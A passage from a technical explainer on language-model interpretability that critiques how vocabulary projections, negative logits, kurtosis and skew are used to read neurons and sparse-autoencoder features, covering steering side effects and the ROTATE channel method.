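They did this to "Wasserstein neurons", whose pre-activations on real text are furthest from a normal distribution. These neurons give very different values for nearly identical inputs. Treating the top 2 percent in each layer doubled the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5 percent. Treating the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from treating 1 percent of Wasserstein neurons, the researchers had to treat about 20 percent of the most ordinary neurons in Qwen, 35 percent in Llama and 50 percent in Mistral.

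The damage was mainly to grammar. Kong and colleagues gave the models pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which one the models assigned a higher probability. Accuracy dropped sharply when they treated 1 percent of Wasserstein neurons, but hardly changed in the control that raised perplexity by the same amount. In Llama, the extra loss was concentrated on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles. The ICLR 2026 version of *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* adds that the control did more harm on benchmarks unrelated to grammar. General damage to the model therefore can't explain the result.

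Neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B shows how negative values can carry information. Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and looked at the ten pairs that the neuron separated most relative to their similarity. One of the most separated pairs was "For" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative but differed in size. GeLU turns −0.75 into −0.17 and −4 into almost exactly zero, so the neuron can add a small negative multiple of its output vector for one token of such a pair and almost nothing for the other.

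The controls matched the number of neurons or the rise in perplexity, but not how much the treatment changed each layer's output. Wasserstein neurons in these models are unusual mainly in their negative range, so clamping them may simply change the output more. The early layers also mattered most. Treating only the first four layers of Llama increased errors by 20 percent on words like "ever", which need a negation or something similar nearby. A vocabulary projection is a poor guide to a neuron's role in those layers, so the study doesn't show that late neurons suppress or promote tokens through negative gate terms. Rounding such terms to zero is a habit from ReLU models, where it is correct, but the study shows that it isn't safe in these models without a test.

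### Reading each sign as a separate effect

For a gated neuron, the projection becomes interpretable as raising or lowering tokens only in combination with activation data. A sound procedure would have five steps:

1. Run the model on a large and varied sample of text. Record the signs of the gate term and the linear term at each position, with the frequency, average and extremes of the activation in each of the four combinations.
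2. State which signs the weights have. A weight-only study could flip neurons until $\cos(w_{in}, w_{gate})$ is positive, and a study with activation data could flip them until the strongest activation is positive. Either convention makes two analyses of the same neuron comparable.
3. For combinations with a positive activation, read the projection as it is. For those with a negative activation, reverse every value first, so that the lowest tokens become the ones the neuron raises.
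4. Read the texts for each combination separately, including the weak ones, and check how likely the affected tokens were before the neuron acted.
5. Remove one combination at a time and measure the change in the tokens' total probability and in the loss. The method of Kong and colleagues does this for the two combinations with a negative gate term together, and the same kind of clamp on the linear term would separate them.

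Gerstner and Schütze completed the first step for all neurons in OLMo-7B in only about five days on a single GPU. In their records, neurons with a more negative $\cos(w_{in}, w_{out})$ also tend to have open gates more often, so a neuron that opposes what it detects may act at a large share of positions.

The "John" neuron would need only one entry in such a catalogue, since only its negative activations are strong. Neuron 31.9634 would need at least two, one for lowering "again" before words like "meanwhile" and one for raising it after "once". A count of suppression neurons could then include only the first effect, instead of assigning the whole neuron to one class.

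## Negative logits of sparse-autoencoder features

Gated neurons are hard to classify because their activations can have either sign. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a few active parts, called features. For a state $x$ of the residual stream, the rebuilt version is

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) \geq 0$$

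where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given text. The vocabulary projection of a feature is $W_U d_i$, just as it is $W_U w_{out}$ for a neuron. Since activations are never negative, a token with a negative value always gets a lower logit from the direct path when the feature is active.

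A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, whereas a feature of the residual stream describes content that earlier layers have already put there. "This feature lowers the logit of a token" is therefore shorthand for saying that the content it describes lowers the logit.

### What a feature dashboard shows

The website Neuronpedia has a page, or dashboard, for each of a very large number of features. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a dashboard contains statistics, the texts on which the feature is most active, often an automatically written explanation, and two lists of tokens. The "positive logits" are the tokens with the highest values in the projection, and the "negative logits" are those with the lowest. Many dashboards also include a histogram of the whole projection.

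The lists of a feature's most positive and most negative logits often differ in quality. For one feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia lists " Dashboard" at 2.17. The lowest value is only −0.36, and the lowest tokens include " EconPapers", "wine" and "Bitter". For a feature in layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B labeled "guidance on how to", the negative logits on Neuronpedia are mostly for fragments of characters, with values around −0.1.

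Sometimes a feature's lowest tokens are coherent but belong to its own topic, so reading them as the opposite of that topic would be a mistake. For a feature labeled "documentation links and related topics", Neuronpedia lists "Introduction", "Installation" and "Concepts" among the highest tokens, and forms of "documentation" and "official" in several languages as the lowest. (The page shows the low values without minus signs.) This resembles the "school" neuron in OPT, which raises "girl" and "district" and lowers "school".

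Automatic explanations of a feature may not take into account the tokens with the lowest logits. At least one labelling method on Neuronpedia gives a language model the activating text and the ten tokens with the highest logits, but not those with the lowest.

### Sorting features by shape

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) took the statistics that Gurnee and colleagues had used for neurons and applied them to SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They chose the layer arbitrarily and describe the work as an informal post.

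Most projections looked roughly normal, with some outliers that were often related words. In feature 6649, a typical example, the highest tokens relate to statistics and the lowest have no apparent theme. Other projections were clearly lopsided or had two humps. Bloom and Lin plotted skew against kurtosis, coloured each feature by its standard deviation, and described four classes.

| Class | Standard deviation | Skew | Kurtosis | What the features do |
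|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local context features | low | positive | high | raise a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Partition features | high | positive | low | split the vocabulary by leading space and capital letter |
| Prediction features | 0.03 to 0.07 | strongly positive | no condition | raise a set such as digits, all-capitals tokens or one verb form |
| Suppression features | no condition | negative | low | lower a broad set of tokens |

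They gave no exact thresholds for the classes and didn't count the features in each, so the table is more a guide to the plot than a classification.

### Two meanings of "suppression"

By definition, suppression neurons have negative skew and high kurtosis. Bloom and Lin report this definition correctly, but their suppression features have negative skew and low kurtosis. These features act on much of the vocabulary rather than on a small set of tokens.

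The clean cases from earlier are classified differently as neurons than as features. A direction that lowers 350 year tokens by the same amount has a skew of −11.9 and a kurtosis of 142. It is a clear suppression neuron, but as a feature it fits none of the four classes well. A direction that lowers 30 percent of the vocabulary and raises the rest has a skew of −0.87 and a kurtosis of 1.76, which would make it a suppression feature but not a suppression neuron.

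The suppression features and suppression neurons counted in the same layer could therefore have no vocabulary-projection shape in common. Finding suppression features in layer 8 also doesn't show that the suppression Lad and colleagues observed in final layers starts earlier, because they counted something else.

Bloom and Lin say the line between partition and suppression features is also unclear. Part of the reason may be that most of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space (33,135 of 50,257, by their count). A feature that lowers these tokens by 1 and raises all the others by 1 has a skew of +0.67 and a kurtosis of 1.45, so it looks like a partition feature. Reversing its direction changes the skew to −0.67, which makes it a suppression feature. The partition neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium raises tokens with a leading space, so an idealized version of it would also count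 as suppression.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens and found that many come in such mirror-image pairs, with nearly opposite directions. Because activations can't be negative, the autoencoder uses two features to represent both directions along one line. If a pair like this splits the vocabulary by whether tokens begin with a space, one feature would be labeled a partition feature and the other a suppression feature under Bloom and Lin's scheme, although both split the vocabulary in the same way.

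Reporting the skew and kurtosis values would avoid most of this confusion. If a study needs a label, "broad" or "narrow" suppression would at least distinguish the two shapes.

### Token-set enrichment

Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis, a test from biology, to find out which tokens a feature separates from the rest. The original test ranks genes, for example by how active they are in a diseased tissue, and checks whether a known group of genes tends to be near the top or bottom. They replaced the genes with tokens, ranked by their values in a feature's projection.

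The test goes down the ranking and keeps a running sum, which rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In the simplest version, for a set of $n$ tokens in a vocabulary of $V$, the steps are

$$+\frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for a token in the set}, \qquad -\frac{1}{V-n} \ \text{ for any other token}$$

and the score is the sum's furthest point from zero. If all the tokens in the set are at the top, the score is 1, and if they are all at the bottom it is −1. A random set of 350 GPT-2 tokens would typically reach only about 0.05 in either direction.

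This version uses only the order of the tokens, so changing the zero point doesn't affect it. However, it ignores size, so lowering all year tokens by slightly more than everything else gives the same score as lowering them by a great deal. The variance test of Gurnee and colleagues accounts for size, so the two tests complement each other. Both require someone to think of the right set of tokens first.

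Bloom and Lin used sets based on spelling, such as the 1,691 tokens made up of digits or the 2,775 made up of capital letters, and sets of verb forms from an automatic grammar tagger. The top-token list for feature 89 suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but the test and a histogram split by set membership suggested that it promotes all-capitals tokens in general.

Feature 5382 had the highest score, for verbs ending in "ing". The tagger had also labelled "Viking", "Ring" and "String" as such verbs, but the feature didn't promote them, so it was more accurate than the labels. Feature 18006 scored high for both past participles and past-tense verbs, which overlap too much for the test to show which it promotes.

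Feature 4467 is the clearest case of a pattern that is hard to see in the dashboard's token lists. Bloom and Lin could not easily tell from the dashboard what the feature does. When they coloured the histogram by whether each token starts with a space, it separated into two groups, and the feature clearly raises the tokens without a leading space. The pattern involves the whole vocabulary, so ten tokens from either end were unlikely to reveal it.

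Bloom and Lin's version of the test provides little evidence about suppression because, to keep the plots manageable, they included only the top 5,000 features by skew, which leaves out those with a long tail on the low side. They also didn't correct for testing many features and sets at once, so their scores can help find candidates but aren't evidence of significance.

### Do the lowest tokens show what a feature inhibits?

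A common reading is that the highest tokens show what a feature promotes and the lowest show what it suppresses. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) write in *SCOPE* that negative logits "expose the concepts" a feature inhibits. Their method stops models from reproducing copyrighted text by finding features that respond more to copyrighted passages than to general text and setting them to zero while the model writes.

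If the lowest tokens revealed an inhibited concept, they should at least have something in common. The lists for the six features that Zhang and colleagues show mostly don't:

| Feature | Some of the highest tokens | Some of the lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 11848 | "analysis" (1.23), "analyze" (1.00) | "HomeAsUpEnabled" (−0.58), "GoogleFonts" (−0.54) |
| 12993 | "aristocratic" (0.53), "elegante" (0.35) | "AndEndTag" (−0.68), "pleafure" (−0.50) |
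| 15445 | "butterknife" (0.33), "Tell" (0.29) | "disambiguazione" (−0.95), "HideFlags" (−0.64) |

The lowest-valued tokens of the other three are similar, mostly names from program code, odd words from various languages, and old spellings such as "pleafure", where a long s has become an f. It's hard to see why an analysis feature would lower the logit of a token for Google's fonts. In four of the six cases, the lowest value is further from zero than the highest, so a large negative value isn't evidence that a token is meaningful.

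The same kinds of tokens appear at the bottom for unrelated features, which suggests that the cause is the tokens rather than the features. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about eight should lie more than four standard deviations below the mean even if the values are normally distributed noise. Rare tokens with unusual vectors are especially likely to be among the lowest. One could check for this by comparing a feature's lowest tokens with those of random directions and other features in the same layer, and disregarding any that are usually near the bottom.

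"Inhibits" also implies that the tokens might otherwise have appeared. After ordinary modern text, "pleafure" already has almost no probability, so lowering its logit doesn't noticeably change the output. None of this affects SCOPE's main results, because the method selects features by their activations, not by the tokens with the lowest logits.

Bloom and Lin noticed that negative logits are often uninterpretable and that a feature's top positive and negative tokens rarely both make sense. Feature 2896 is a plausible exception. It stood out because common boys' names scored much higher than girls' names on the enrichment test. Its high-logit tokens also include titles such as "Mr", and its ten lowest tokens are strongly associated with women, so it isn't really a name feature. It often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his", where a male continuation is more likely.

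The low end of the projection seems to show what the feature suppresses here. But Bloom and Lin point out that a search for suppression features would have missed this one, because its projection lacks negative skew. They found the low end only because they happened to test names and then looked at the whole dashboard.

Sun and colleagues searched the lowest logits more systematically. For each feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, they took the 100 tokens with the highest logits and the 100 with the lowest, and looked for features where at least 90 percent of either group began with the same letter. They found 114 such features, which boost or suppress tokens by their first letter. The lowest-logit tokens can be as coherent here as the highest, though they share a first letter rather than a concept.

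The same study also found autoencoder counterparts of entropy neurons, features for which neither list is of much use. These features lie largely in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, and they mostly promote tokens that were rare in training. Removing one pair of them lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, but much less when the researchers held the normalisation fixed.

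### Subtracting a feature

The low end matters most when people use a feature to change a model's behaviour, which they call steering. To make a model avoid a topic, they can subtract the topic's feature from the residual stream. Subtracting $s\,d$ changes the logit of token $t$ directly by

$$\Delta \ell_t = -s\, z_t$$

so every token with a negative value gets a higher logit. If feature 15445 in the table above is subtracted strongly enough to lower "butterknife" by 1, it raises "disambiguazione" by 2.9. Whatever the lowest tokens are, meaningful or not, subtraction promotes them.

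Setting an active feature to zero, as SCOPE does, has a milder effect. It removes only the feature's own contribution, so the tokens it suppressed return to the logits they would have had without it. Subtracting a fixed amount can raise their logits above that level, and it does so even where the feature wasn't active.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. Steerling learned directions for named concepts during training, rather than through an autoencoder added afterwards. The last step before the unembedding adds up these directions, so a concept's projection gives its exact direct contribution to the logits. When the researchers subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up.

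Their solution is to apply the subtraction to the logits and leave out the negative values. With $e_c$ for the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and $W_v$ for the unembedding row of token $v$, the new logit is

$$\ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\; W_v \cdot e_c)$$

The logits of tokens that align with the concept go down, and all other logits stay the same. Suppose the concept's tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and a value of 1, one odd token has a probability of 0.001 and a value of −1, and the rest have a value of 0.

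| | Concept's tokens | Other tokens | Odd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Plain subtraction, strength 4 | 0.024 | 0.859 | 0.118 |
| Masked subtraction, strength 4 | 0.027 | 0.971 | 0.002 |
| Plain subtraction, strength 8 | under 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.882 |
| Masked subtraction, strength 8 | under 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

At a strength of 4, both methods nearly eliminate the concept. At 8, plain subtraction makes the odd token the most likely output. Even with the mask, the odd token's probability more than doubles, because tokens whose logits are unchanged gain the probability that the others lose.

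The mask's result, unlike that of plain subtraction, depends on the projection's zero point, which is set by convention. Centring the unembedding first would therefore be a sensible precaution.

The mask also covers only part of the intervention. To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues combine the masked part with an unmasked subtraction from the internal state at every layer from a chosen one onward. This subtraction can still raise tokens that have negative values in the concept's projection. They scale the strength of this kind of steering by the highest value in the projection. If the lowest value is further from zero, as for feature 15445, the largest unwanted increase can exceed the largest intended decrease.

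Other forms of steering can change sign between contexts. For example, clamping a feature to a fixed activation $c$ adds $(c - f)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $f$ is the feature's original activation. With $c = 5$, clamping subtracts $3d$ in a context where $f = 8$ and adds $4d$ in one where $f = 1$, so the low tokens rise in the first context and fall in the second. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids clamping for this reason and adds a fixed amount instead. It also measures how much other features in later layers change, a side effect that a list of tokens would not show.

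Subtracting a feature can still work as intended. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives at every step of a reasoning model's output. On competition mathematics problems, this behaviour fell from 13 to 9 occurrences per response, and the reasoning became 14 percent shorter. According to the paper, this result is preliminary, and balancing efficiency against accuracy will probably require finer control.

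### Which features act on the output

All of this concerns the direct path from a feature to the logits. The two token lists matter more in practice if more features work mainly through that path.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose highest tokens clearly belong together. A feature passed if its ten highest tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its influence was concentrated on few tokens. Averaged across layers, 24.0 percent of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 percent in the 9B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50 percent in the last. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Moving the cut-offs hardly changed the pattern across layers.

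They then switched off 100 of these features per layer in two of the models, each on the text where it was most active, and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. The change was larger than for a comparison feature in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, with medians of 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. They compared only the size of the change, not its direction, and didn't test the lowest tokens.

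For a typical feature, the top-token list is a poor predictor of what steering does. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) amplified features on 100 neutral prompts, such as "Findings show that", and compared the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking with the 25 highest tokens in the projection. The overlap was 12.6 percent in GPT-2 small and 6 to 8 percent in two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen 3 model, or about two or three tokens out of 25. This is far more than chance, but most of the tokens a feature promotes aren't on its list.

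The overlap was smaller for features in earlier layers, which have more of the network between them and the output. When Lee and colleagues added a linear estimate of what later layers do with the feature, the overlap rose only to between 9 and 15 percent. They scored only promoted tokens, but later layers also change the effect of subtracting a feature. The negative logits should therefore predict the side effects of subtraction fairly well near the output, but much less well in the middle of a model.

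Some features mainly reflect the input. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top tokens are all forms of "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature represented the current word, which later layers used to predict the next one. By contrast, amplifying a feature in layer 22 with "hair" at the top made the model write about hair.

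Arad and colleagues told such features apart by amplifying each one on the prompt "In my experience," and checking whether any of its 20 highest tokens became likely. A cut-off of 0.01 on this score removed about 60 percent of features, and steering with the remaining ones worked better. They report a two- to threefold improvement on a public steering benchmark, measured against the results published alongside the benchmark. Within their own experiments, the best cut-off raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, so a good part of the reported improvement came from other differences in the set-up.

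Activations alone aren't enough for choosing which features to steer with either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour weren't the best set for producing it.

Even features with nearly identical top tokens can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features from a related kind of network, a cross-layer transcoder, that both fire on "green" and have forms of "green" as their top tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it. The second feature feeds into later features for colour codes, and subtracting it changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which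 is blue.

They also gave a language model groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would steer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens with the highest logits improved the score to 0.446, and adding the later features that each feature connects to improved it to 0.381. With only ten groups, the difference between the first two scores could easily be noise.

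## Whether high kurtosis marks a single concept

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to be polysemantic, which means that one neuron mixes unrelated concepts. If the weights showed which neurons are monosemantic, with a single concept each, researchers could often do without the second network. Avrahamy and colleagues propose the kurtosis of the vocabulary projection as such a sign. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

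1. A neuron with one job moves a small set of related tokens.
2. A projection that moves a small set of tokens has high kurtosis.
3. So a neuron whose projection has high kurtosis has one job.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. It also requires that neurons with several jobs rarely have high kurtosis.

### From one job to high kurtosis, and back

Low kurtosis is weak evidence that a neuron mixes concepts, because many neurons have a single function that doesn't involve a small set of tokens. For example, the partition neuron that separates tokens with a leading space from the rest is easy to describe but has low kurtosis. Token-frequency neurons shift logits across the whole vocabulary, and entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, so the kurtosis of their projections is little help in identifying their role. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that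 their approach leaves out neurons that regulate confidence or track position.

The link from few tokens to high kurtosis is arithmetic, but it holds only if those tokens stand out enough from the background. (The noisy neuron described earlier lowered 350 tokens by three standard deviations, and its kurtosis was only 3.5.)

The step back from high kurtosis to one job has some mathematical support. Suppose an output vector is the sum of $n$ equally strong parts, one per concept, whose values are independent across the vocabulary. If each part alone has an excess kurtosis of $K$, then

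$$\text{excess kurtosis of the sum} = \frac{K}{n}$$

Mixing concepts makes a projection look more like a normal distribution, but its kurtosis $K$ also depends on how many tokens each concept has. In GPT-2, a neuron that raises 100 tokens equally and leaves the rest alone has a kurtosis of about 500. The kurtosis is about 48 if the neuron raises 1,000 tokens instead, whether they belong to one concept or to ten unrelated concepts of 100 tokens each. Both values are far above the cut-off of 10 that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2.

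One or two stray tokens can also produce high kurtosis, so anyone who ranks neurons by kurtosis should check how much of it remains after removing the most extreme tokens.

The tokens in a peaked projection are still likely to be related. Words like "ride" and "riding" tend to have similar rows in the unembedding, so an output vector that strongly raises one usually raises the other too. But the tokens can still form two separate groups, since an output vector can point partly towards words for riding and partly towards words for parents.

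### Known concept neurons

Avrahamy and colleagues tested their idea on "concept vectors", neuron output vectors that Hong and colleagues had found in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Each vector strongly promotes one concept, and ablating its neuron makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis relative to random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

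The comparison is partly circular, because these neurons stand out by having clear themes in their projections. It also shows only that neurons with a known concept tend to have high kurtosis. The share of high-kurtosis neurons that are concept vectors depends on how common concept vectors are. If they made up 1 percent of all neurons, they would make up about 5 percent of those above the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B, since half of the concept vectors and a tenth of all neurons lie above it. In OLMo-7B, they would make up 10 percent of those above the 95th percentile. The other neurons above these percentiles could also be monosemantic, but this comparison can't show that.

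Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis while OLMo 2 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens. The median excess kurtosis of its output vectors started near zero, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, so models learn high kurtosis. Some of the rise could come from the unembedding, because token vectors of uneven length raise the kurtosis even of random directions. But kurtosis was highest in layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, and these differences must come from the neurons because all layers share one unembedding. A neuron with high kurtosis could still have more than one concept.

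### How ROTATE works

If high kurtosis marks a single concept, a low-kurtosis neuron might be a mixture of several peaked directions. Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE to find these directions, which they call vocabulary channels, from the weights alone. For a weight vector $w$, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector $h$ and use it to reflect $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length:

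$$v = \left(I - \frac{2hh^\top}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right) w$$

2. Project $v$ onto the vocabulary and calculate the excess kurtosis $K$ of the result. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent to minimise the loss

$$L = -\lambda \log(1 + K) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

3. Save $v$ as a channel, and mask every token whose value lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so that it no longer counts towards the kurtosis.
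4. Start again with a new $h$, until there are 50 channels.

Masking keeps the search from returning to the same direction. In a test with 20 rounds per neuron, the channels accounted for 78 percent of the weight vector's length with masking and 19 percent without it. Avrahamy and colleagues also mask known under-trained tokens from the start, because these tokens' extreme lengths often drew the search to them.

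The loss rewards high kurtosis and penalises distance from the neuron. The reflection can turn $w$ into any vector $v$ of the same length, by setting $h = w - v$, so it restricts only the length. This probably explains why combining two reflections into a true rotation made almost no difference. Only the cosine term keeps a channel close to its neuron, and it does so weakly. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the values tested, a rise in excess kurtosis from 1 to 19 offsets a fall in the cosine from 1 to 0.31.

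The search might therefore find groups of related tokens that exist in the unembedding whatever neuron it starts from. Avrahamy and colleagues report that a neuron's 50 channels together reconstruct its weight vector with a cosine above 0.95, but this doesn't rule that out. In their best setting, two channels of the same neuron had an average cosine of about 0.22. Fifty random directions that each have a cosine of 0.47 with the weight vector would have the same average cosine with each other, and together they would reconstruct the vector with a cosine of 0.97.

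The tokens' ranks are also ambiguous. For 20 Gemma 2 neurons, 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the raw projection, with a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that channels reveal tokens that the raw projection hides. But tokens drawn at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, and a mixture of tokens from both ends of the projection could also have a median near the middle.

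### Testing the channels on text

Running the model gives better evidence. Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split each neuron's gate vector into channels and had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and best-matching texts.

The faithfulness test used 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 unrelated ones, all written by a language model. The channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the fitting sentences. In the completeness test, a judge model was given a text that activated the neuron and five descriptions, one from the neuron's best-matching channel and four from other neurons, and picked the best explanation. Each table cell gives faithfulness first and completeness second.

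| Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.60 |
| SAE features, described the same way | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.42 |
| SAE features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.49 |
| Chance | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 |

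ROTATE did best throughout, but the features it was compared with came from autoencoders trained on the whole residual stream, not on single neurons. A simpler method grouped the 50 highest tokens of the raw projection, masked them, and repeated this on the remaining tokens. On 20 Gemma neurons, it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness, which is worse than the judge would have done by guessing.

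The channels therefore contain information about their neurons. But more than half of the Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test, so a direction near a neuron can have high kurtosis without corresponding to anything that reliably makes the neuron fire. The scores also apply to gate vectors, while a neuron's direct effect on the logits depends on its output vector.

Avrahamy and colleagues then removed single channels. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the weight vector becomes

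$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\, v$$

They assigned each of a gate vector's 1,000 most activating texts to the channel that matched it best. Removing a channel drove the activation towards zero on the texts assigned to it and left it almost unchanged on the others. Some of this separation follows from how they assigned the texts. For an input $x$, removing channel $v$ from gate vector $w$ lowers $w \cdot x$ by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$, and they had assigned texts to $v$ because $v \cdot x$ was large.

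A neuron writes all its output channels whenever it fires, so output vectors needed a different test. Avrahamy and colleagues gave the model a prompt that repeats words such as "cat" and "hello", replaced the next input embedding with a scaled-up output vector, and let the model generate text. Removing a channel reduced the share of generated tokens that were among its top 50 tokens by 87 to 90 percent. Removing a different channel of the same neuron increased that share by 14 to 24 percent on average. But the standard deviations were 55 to 60 percentage points, so channels often affected one another considerably in individual cases. The test also measures how the model processes the vector as an input token, which may differ from how it processes the neuron's output in a middle layer.

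### Skew and the two signs

Kurtosis ignores sign, so it can't show whether a channel raises or lowers its tokens' logits. The cosine term in ROTATE's loss favours channels that point the same way as the neuron, and Avrahamy and colleagues then use skew to separate the two cases. As with whole neurons, a negative activation reverses every effect.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B fires positively on text about negation or minus signs and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817".

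| Output channel | Skew | Effect of a positive activation | Effect of a negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing brackets in code | 8.7 | raises | lowers |
| dashes | 6.3 | raises | lowers |
| "negative", "positive" | 4.6 | raises | lowers |
| "wasn't", "didn't" | −4.1 | lowers | raises |
| "until" in several languages | −4.2 | lowers | raises |
| "wait", "waiting" | −4.2 | lowers | raises |

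The neuron has a coherent role for each sign. A single kurtosis value for its whole projection would combine the tails of both.

Splitting by sign also improved descriptions of what makes neurons fire. For 20 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues used the skew of the channels in $w_{in}$ to write separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. On positive activations, the separate descriptions won 78 percent of their comparisons with other versions, while a version that used all channels won 35 percent.

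For 150 Llama neurons, a judge preferred the resulting descriptions to those from an established automated method in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons on texts that moderately activated the neurons. On the most activating texts, the descriptions roughly tied with those from a method that combines example texts with the raw projection.

### How common are neurons with one job?

Kurtosis is most useful for finding single-concept neurons if such neurons are rare. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

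These numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one concept. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one function expanding to related text, but a stricter rater might count two concepts. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the analysis tool covered only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

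If the estimate is right, high kurtosis can only slightly raise the chance that a neuron has one job. Suppose 90 percent of neurons have one job, and researchers call the top 10 percent by kurtosis "peaked". Even if every peaked neuron has one job, eight out of nine single-job neurons aren't peaked. ROTATE's assumption that low-kurtosis neurons are mixtures would then be wrong for most of them.

Part of the conflict comes from whether poles or neurons are being counted. Neuron 9005 could count as two clean poles for Cammarata, while Avrahamy and colleagues describe it as one neuron with two functions. If each pole independently had a 90 percent chance of being clean, both poles would be clean in only 81 percent of neurons.

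Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's firings in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second group for tornadoes.

Given only a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating the neuron's activations from its description repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing it. Random text is an easy comparison because few random passages resemble what a Colorado neuron responds to. A neuron could do well on both tests regardless of the kurtosis of its vocabulary projection.

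testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader concern, that results like these depend on the prompts researchers choose, although one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations. Kurtosis avoids this problem because it comes from the weights, but for the same reason it can't show which of a neuron's possible effects occur in practice.

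### The Anthropic result and its readout

Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts that a neuron contributes to the output rather than those that make it fire. In about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts. By this standard, the "John" neuron contributes a single concept, even though it fires for both a password cracker and a Gospel author.

They did not use the plain projection. They read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final residual stream on average. The documentation of *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, gives the formula

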